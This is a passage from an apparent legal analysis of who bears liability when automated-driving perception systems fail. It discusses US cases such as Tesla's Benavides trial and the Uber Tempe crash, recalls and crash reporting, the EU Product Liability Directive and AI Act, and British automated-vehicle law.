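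Evidence of earlier crashes can show what a manufacturer knew. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that Judge Bloom admitted evidence of other Autopilot accidents over Tesla's objection. She also criticised the claimants' lawyers for taking some of Musk's statements out of context.

Hiding or losing records can hurt a maker more than what the records contain. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the claimants did not exist. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that a family in another Florida case has asked for sanctions that would end the case in its favour. The family says Tesla repeatedly refused to hand over records of impact tests on the underside of its cars.

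A developer should keep the test plan, the results, the software version and the reasons for leaving cases out. Those reasons are especially useful if the developer recorded them before a crash. Federal courts generally don't let claimants use a later repair to prove that the original product was defective, although developers sometimes worry that fixing a fault will look like an admission. Courts may allow evidence of the repair for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible when the maker disputes this.

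### Drivers, suppliers, operators and owners

Prosecutors charged only the safety driver after the 2018 Tempe crash. In March 2019 a county prosecutor in Arizona found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks of the crash.

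The driver had been looking away from the road, so the case against her was straightforward. But Uber had designed the software that discarded the pedestrian's past positions and delayed braking. Criminal law makes it easier to prosecute one person's lapse than a series of engineering decisions by many people. In a civil case, a jury can divide the blame between the driver and the company, as the Benavides jury did.

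In many states, a supplier is also liable if its component was defective, or if it played a substantial part in fitting the component into a defective product. If a supplier sells a camera with a stated limit for low sun and the carmaker ignores that limit, the carmaker is the more likely target of a claim. The claimant would have a better case against the supplier if the supplier knew the stated limit was wrong. Contracts between the companies often determine which one finally pays, but they don't stop an injured third party from suing both.

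A fleet operator can be negligent if it keeps sending cars into conditions in which its cars have already failed, or if it doesn't clean their sensors. Many states also hold companies that carry paying passengers to a higher standard of care. A private owner who ignores a recall notice or covers a camera may be partly at fault. In Florida, a car's owner is generally liable if someone else drives it negligently with permission, but a federal law protects rental companies from liability based on ownership alone.

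### When no human is expected to watch

The companies behind a driverless car can't use their usual defence that a person should have been paying attention. The Benavides jury assessed total compensatory damages at about $129 million, and Tesla owes only a third of that because McGee was responsible for the rest. If the car had been driverless and nobody outside the companies was at fault, those companies would have owed the full amount. A warning in the manual wouldn't help them either, because a passenger in the back seat can't take over.

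Level 3 systems fall in between, because the driver may look away but must take over when alerted. Responsibility for a crash would depend partly on whether the alert came early enough for the driver to respond, so the alert and handover times from the earlier track tests could become central evidence.

Proving a design defect in a neural network is expensive and may require several experts. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, have proposed that courts instead judge a "computer driver" as they judge a human one. If a careful human would have seen a pale trailer and braked, and the car did not, the car would be treated as negligent and its maker would be responsible, whether or not anyone had tested for trailers. The proposal makes ordinary cases simpler, but it is less helpful when the car fails in a way no human would or avoids a crash that most humans would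 have had.

States have begun to adapt their traffic laws. In Florida, an automated driving system counts as the vehicle's operator while it is engaged. In California, since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a car with no human driver breaks a traffic law. A recorded violation can help a claimant show that the car drove badly, but these rules don't decide who pays for an injury.

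### Recalls and crash reports

Some duties apply even if nobody sues. A US vehicle maker that decides its product has a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, notify owners and fix the defect for free. If the maker disagrees that there is a defect, NHTSA can order a recall, which the maker can challenge in court. A recall can be required even if nobody was hurt. Zoox's smoke recall, for example, followed an event without injuries.

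A maker can't avoid this duty by declining to investigate, because a federal court has held that the duty also begins when the maker should have determined that a defect exists. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, an appeals court held that a vehicle can be defective if a significant number fail in normal operation, including through misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. Relying too much on a driver-assistance system may count as such misuse.

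Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and Level 2 driver-assistance systems. It relaxed some of the requirements in June 2025. The reports can alert the agency to a hazard that nobody tested for, but only if they are complete. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its initial reports. It later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and admitted in a separate criminal case that it had submitted a false report.

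### Claims that nobody tested

Advertising law is stricter about missing tests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, requires companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. A company that advertises that its system "detects all trailers in any light" without suitable tests can break the law even if no car crashes and the claim later turns out to be true.

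In November 2024, the FTC accused Evolv Technologies of making false claims about how well its walk-through scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. The scanners use sensors and AI to tell the two apart. According to the complaint, a scanner at a school missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and a student was then stabbed with it. After staff raised the scanner's sensitivity, about half of its alarms were false.

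Evolv's settlement prohibits unsupported claims about its scanners' performance and gave some schools the option to cancel their contracts. It does not set a minimum detection rate, so Evolv can still sell an imperfect scanner if it describes the scanner accurately. A school considering such a product should ask for the test results behind each claim, including which knives the testers used and how many harmless items set off the alarm.

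Buyers can bring similar claims without a crash. Tesla is asking a federal appeals court to break up classes of customers who say it misled them about self-driving, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. The company argues there is no proof that every buyer saw the statement in question on its website.

### Attempts to change the law in 2026

A Florida bill, SB 1616, would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, according to Electrek, but its sponsor can reintroduce it. A limit that applied whether or not the maker had tested foreseeable hazards would weaken the incentive to test, though supporters can argue that unpredictable awards discourage useful safety features. A narrower law could protect makers that publish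 their system's operational design domain (ODD), enforce it in software and keep records of tests at its edges.

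## Who is liable in the European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless. The rule dates from 1985, and the EU has rewritten it for products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. Great Britain still uses a version of the 1985 rule, but if a self-driving car causes a crash there, its insurer has to pay the victim first. Under both systems, a maker may escape product liability if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. A maker may therefore be liable for a defect that a test could have revealed, even if it never ran that test.

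### The new Product Liability Directive

A directive is a European Union law that each member state has to write into its own law. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. Only individuals can claim, so a haulage company whose trailer is wrecked has to rely on other law.

The directive counts software as a product, whether it is installed in a car or used by a hospital over the internet. It exempts free, open-source software developed outside any business, but a carmaker that builds an exempt detector into its cars is still liable for the detector's defects.

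The new directive's original text applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old directive covered only those placed on the market before that date, so neither would have covered products released on the day itself. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December". The date applies to each car, not each model, so two identical cars can fall under different rules if the maker supplied one on 8 December and the other a day later.

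### What makes a perception system defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the expectations of the public at large. According to the recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law), warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes a user's lapse of concentration. A warning in the manual about low sun would therefore give a carmaker little protection.

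If a product is meant to prevent harm, as an emergency braking system is, the court also considers whether it failed to do so. The court can find a product defective because another from the same production series was defective. That could matter a great deal for a detector, since every car with the same software probably fails on the same inputs. A recall or a later update counts as evidence but does not prove a defect by itself.

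The directive doesn't specify how safe a self-driving car has to be. A car might crash half as often as careful human drivers but miss pale trailers in low sun. The maker can argue that the public is entitled to a low overall risk, while someone injured in such a crash can argue that the public is entitled to a car that detects trailers. The injured person seems to have the better argument, because the hazard is so ordinary. Meeting an acceptance criterion under ISO 21448 may justify releasing the car, but that doesn't mean the victims should bear the cost of the remaining risk.

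### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The maker holds most of the evidence about a detector, so a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order its disclosure. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

A defendant may have to create new documents for disclosure by compiling or classifying its evidence, according to the Council of the European Union's text of the recitals. A court could therefore order a carmaker to list every test it ran with a crossing vehicle in low sun. An empty list would indicate that it ran no such tests.

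In five situations, the court presumes part of the claimant's case unless the maker disproves it:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The maker did not disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect | It withholds its low-sun results |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | Defect | The car lacks a data recorder that the law requires |
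| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect | The car drives into a wall on a clear day |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link | The detector misses vehicles and the car hits one |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Nobody can trace the miss through the neural network |

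The last row matters most for neural networks. The recitals list machine learning as a source of technical complexity, and the claimant does not have to explain how the system works or why it is hard to understand. The claimant might still need an expert to run the same software on similar scenes to show that a defect is likely.

In *Benavides*, the driver's fault cut Tesla's share of the compensation to a third. Under the directive, a third party's fault does not reduce what the maker owes the victim, so a carmaker in Tesla's position would owe the full compensation and could then try to recover the driver's share from the driver. If the injured person was also at fault, the court can reduce the compensation.

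### Faults that appear after release

Makers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software under their control, including an update. A car stays under its maker's control as long as the maker can send it updates. If an update introduces a fault, as Waymo says one did in how its cars behaved around school buses, the maker cannot avoid liability by showing that the car was safe when it was new.

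The same applies if the defect is a lack of updates needed "to maintain safety". This could cover a carmaker that learns its perception system performs poorly in glare and doesn't fix it. A carmaker could argue for a narrower reading, because the recitals discuss missing updates mainly in connection with cybersecurity and state that the directive creates no duty to supply updates. But the article itself is broader and, unlike the recitals, is binding. An owner who negligently fails to install an update may receive less compensation.

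Some updates count as a substantial modification, which makes the car a new product in law. If no safety rule sets the threshold, an update qualifies when it changes the car's original performance or purpose in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates or increases a hazard. An update that lets drivers look away from the road might meet both conditions. If it did, it could bring a car sold in 2025 under the new rules, and it would restart the ten-year period after which most claims expire.

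### How far member states have adopted it

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive. At least five of the 27 are ready, but many will be late. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Slovakia has since followed (Wolf Theiss, *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, 2026). Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October (Januschewsky 2026, in *Neue Produkthaftung*).

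In late November, Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania still had only drafts or bills. Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain as of August, though some may have made progress since.

A country's delay in adopting the directive into national law can hurt claimants, because an injured person generally cannot rely on a directive itself in a claim against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to seek compensation from the state for its delay. Bulgaria's draft law would apply retroactively if parliament passes it after the deadline.

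The national laws will also differ. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), the Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the last presumption in the table, so claimants there might qualify for the presumption more easily. The directive does not expressly allow that change, and the courts may have to decide whether it is valid.

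### The development-risk defence

Under the development-risk defence, a maker is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Courts have to apply the standard in the recitals, "the most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible", so it doesn't matter what the maker itself knew or whether it looked for the defect.

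| Case | Example | Does the defence work? |
|---|---|---|
| Known hazard, no test | Engineers list pale trailers in low sun as a hazard but skip the test | No |
| Published hazard, unknown to the maker | A conference paper describes the failure, but nobody at the company has read it | No, if the paper was accessible |
| No available method could find it | A newly invented road coating scatters lidar pulses in a way nobody predicted | Possibly, until the knowledge exists |

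In the first case, the maker gains nothing by skipping the test. The second case depends on what "accessible" means. In a 1997 case about Britain's version of the defence, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes only in Chinese in a local journal. A European maker might reasonably have missed such research in the 1990s, but online search and machine translation make that excuse much weaker today. A competitor's confidential test results are probably still inaccessible, but the maker could not rely on their secrecy if its own engineers could have found the fault with published methods.

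The third case is hard to establish for a perception system, because testers can show the system almost any object and check its output. A claimant could argue that automatic search methods were available and would have found the failure. The maker could reply that even if a method can find any given failure, it cannot find all of them, and that the defence would be meaningless for software if a fault counted as discoverable whenever unlimited testing would reveal it. The directive doesn't specify how much searching is enough, and no court has yet ruled on the new wording.

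A related dispute concerns how specific the knowledge has to be. In 2001 an English judge held suppliers liable for blood infected with hepatitis C, even though no test at the time could identify the infected bags. The defence failed because the risk was known. A claimant could argue by analogy that everyone knows neural networks miss unfamiliar objects. The comparison is imperfect because an infected bag differs from the intended product, whereas a detector's blind spot exists in every copy. If such general knowledge were enough to defeat the defence, it could never apply to a neural network. A more sensible test would be whether anyone could have known about the type of hazard, such as pale vehicles in low sun, rather than the exact scene.

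The defence can also weaken after a car goes on sale. For a car that receives updates, the relevant knowledge appears to include whatever becomes available while the maker controls the software. Once someone publishes the problem with the road coating, the maker can no longer rely on the problem having been unknown at the time of sale. A maker that wants to use the defence should keep dated records of the methods it tried, the literature it searched and the incidents it reviewed.

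### Where the defence applies, and whether it should

Member states may exclude or restrict the defence. Finland excludes it. Hungary restricts it for medicines and Germany for genetic engineering, neither of which affects cars. Draft laws in Austria, the Czech Republic, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden keep it. Luxembourg excluded it under the old directive and can keep the exclusion if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. A state that wants a new exclusion has to limit it to specific kinds of product and show that it is proportionate and in the public interest. A state could try to justify one for driverless cars.

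Supporters of the defence argue that a maker cannot prevent a defect that nobody can discover, so making it pay would not lead to a safer design. They also argue that insurers cannot price an unknown risk, which could delay useful products. Opponents reply that the victim was even less able to prevent the harm, while the maker earns money from the product and can spread the cost across its customers. They add that without the defence, makers would have a reason to develop better tests.

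The argument about insurance is weaker for cars than for medicines, because motor insurers already set premiums from the frequency and cost of crashes without knowing every cause in advance. For perception systems, the defence will probably succeed so rarely that abolishing it would change the outcome of few cases, but keeping it gives the parties one more technical question to argue over with expensive experts.

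### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires them to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings, for example by having a backup. Developers must state each system's accuracy in its instructions. Under Article 9, developers must also test the systems before release against measures and probability thresholds they set in advance, but the Act doesn't specify the thresholds.

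These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments made that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as some biometric systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need independent safety approval under EU law, including many systems that analyse X-rays.

The AI Act leaves cars to vehicle-approval law instead of applying these duties to them directly, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new approval rules. After a car crash, a claimant would therefore look for a breach of the approval rules, including any that implement the UN regulations of 2026. Proving a breach would trigger the presumption of a defect if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.

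The Commission also proposed an AI liability directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault had led to harm by an AI system. In early 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Claims for harm that the Product Liability Directive does not cover therefore depend on other law, mostly national. This would be the case if police searched a student because a gun detector mistook a crisp packet for a weapon, and the student suffered no recognised injury.

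### Great Britain: the insurer pays first

The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove that the vehicle was defective or that anyone was careless. The person in charge of the vehicle can also claim, unless the accident was entirely their fault for letting it drive itself when that was inappropriate.

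A policy can exclude an insured person's own injuries if the accident resulted from software changes that the policy prohibits, or from failing to install an update that the person knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer must still compensate other victims, but may be able to recover the money from the person responsible.

After paying, the insurer can claim from anyone else who would have been liable to the victim, such as the carmaker. The Act doesn't make the carmaker automatically liable, so the insurer has to prove negligence or a defect under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the old EU directive.

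The 1987 Act gives weaker protection against defective updates than the new directive does. It generally judges a car by its condition, and by which defects could be discovered, when the maker supplied it. If an update two years later introduces a fault, the maker can argue that the defect did not exist when it supplied the car. The insurer would then probably have to prove that the company tested the update carelessly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began a review of product liability in 2025.

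In Northern Ireland, unlike in Great Britain, the new directive automatically replaces the old one under the agreement on Northern Ireland's trade after Brexit, as the law firm CMS's *Product Liability Reform in the UK* explains. By June 2026, Northern Ireland had made no significant progress on implementing it, according to Faegre Drinker. The 2018 Act's insurance rules apply only in Great Britain.

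### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Under the 2024 Act, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. The government has to publish safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

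While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. That person remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts, and must take over if the car signals for it with enough notice. If nobody needs to be ready to drive, a licensed operator handles duties such as responding to breakdowns.

This immunity concerns criminal law, and compensation still comes through the insurer under the 2018 Act. The authorised company can face fines, compliance orders or the loss of its authorisation. It commits a crime if it hides safety information from the regulator or gives false information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Leaving a failed glare test out of an application could therefore lead to prosecution, even if the company would have won a compensation claim.

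The insurance rules in the 2018 Act have been in force since April 2021, but the government had not listed any vehicles to which they applied by the time Parliament passed the 2024 Act. The main authorisation system in the 2024 Act depends on further regulations, and the government plans to have it running in the second half of 2027. It set a date of spring 2026 for a permit scheme covering services that resemble taxis and buses.

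### One crash under both systems

Suppose a self-driving car, supplied in 2028, approaches a junction in low sun. It fails to detect a pale trailer, hits it and throws wreckage onto a waiting cyclist, whose losses come to €1 million or £1 million. The person in the driving seat was allowed to look away, and the lorry driver did nothing wrong. The table compares Germany with England, assuming that the 2024 Act is fully in force and that Britain has not changed its product liability law.

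| Question | Germany | England |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays first? | The car's insurer | The car's insurer |
| Why? | The car's keeper is liable without fault | The 2018 Act makes the insurer liable |
| Whom can the insurer pursue? | The carmaker, and perhaps a supplier | The carmaker, and perhaps a supplier |
| What helps it prove a defect? | Disclosure and the new presumptions | Ordinary court disclosure |
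| Which knowledge counts for the development-risk defence? | Whatever was accessible while the maker controlled the software | Whatever was accessible when the maker supplied the car |
| Who probably pays in the end? | The carmaker | The carmaker, if the insurer proves a defect or negligence |

The cyclist could also sue the carmaker directly in either country, but claiming from the insurer is usually quicker. When the car was driving itself, German law limits the keeper's liability for injuries to €10 million per accident, which is well above this claim. The new directive does not allow such a limit on the carmaker's liability.

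The car's log is the first record that matters, because it shows whether the car was driving itself and whether it signalled the person to take over. If that person ignored a timely signal, the insurer may still have to pay the cyclist, but it has a weaker case against the carmaker.

The insurer then needs the test plan and results for crossing vehicles in low sun. If the detector failed that test and the company released it anyway, the insurer has strong evidence of a defect and of negligence. If the company never ran the test, the development-risk defence still fails in both countries, because the Williston crash made the hazard public in 2016.

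The hardest case for the insurer is one in which the detector passed every test. Suppose it found the trailer in all 300 independent approaches. By the rule of three, its miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. If the fleet meets 100,000 such trailers a year, that result is still compatible with almost 1,000 misses a year. The carmaker has good evidence that it took some care, which helps against a negligence claim, but it has not shown that the car was as safe as people are entitled to expect.

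If a supplier's records show that the camera performed worse in low sun than specified, the carmaker can try to recover the money from the supplier. Under the directive, a small software company can also agree by contract with the carmaker that the carmaker will not seek repayment from it, but the cyclist could still sue the software company.

An insurer may not pursue the maker if suing would cost more than it expects to recover. Suppose experts and lawyers would cost 200,000 and the insurer has a 60% chance of winning. Its expected recovery is 600,000 on the cyclist's claim of 1,000,000, but only 30,000 on a claim of 50,000. Unless insurers combine many small claims about the same software, the maker may never pay for most of the minor crashes the software causes.
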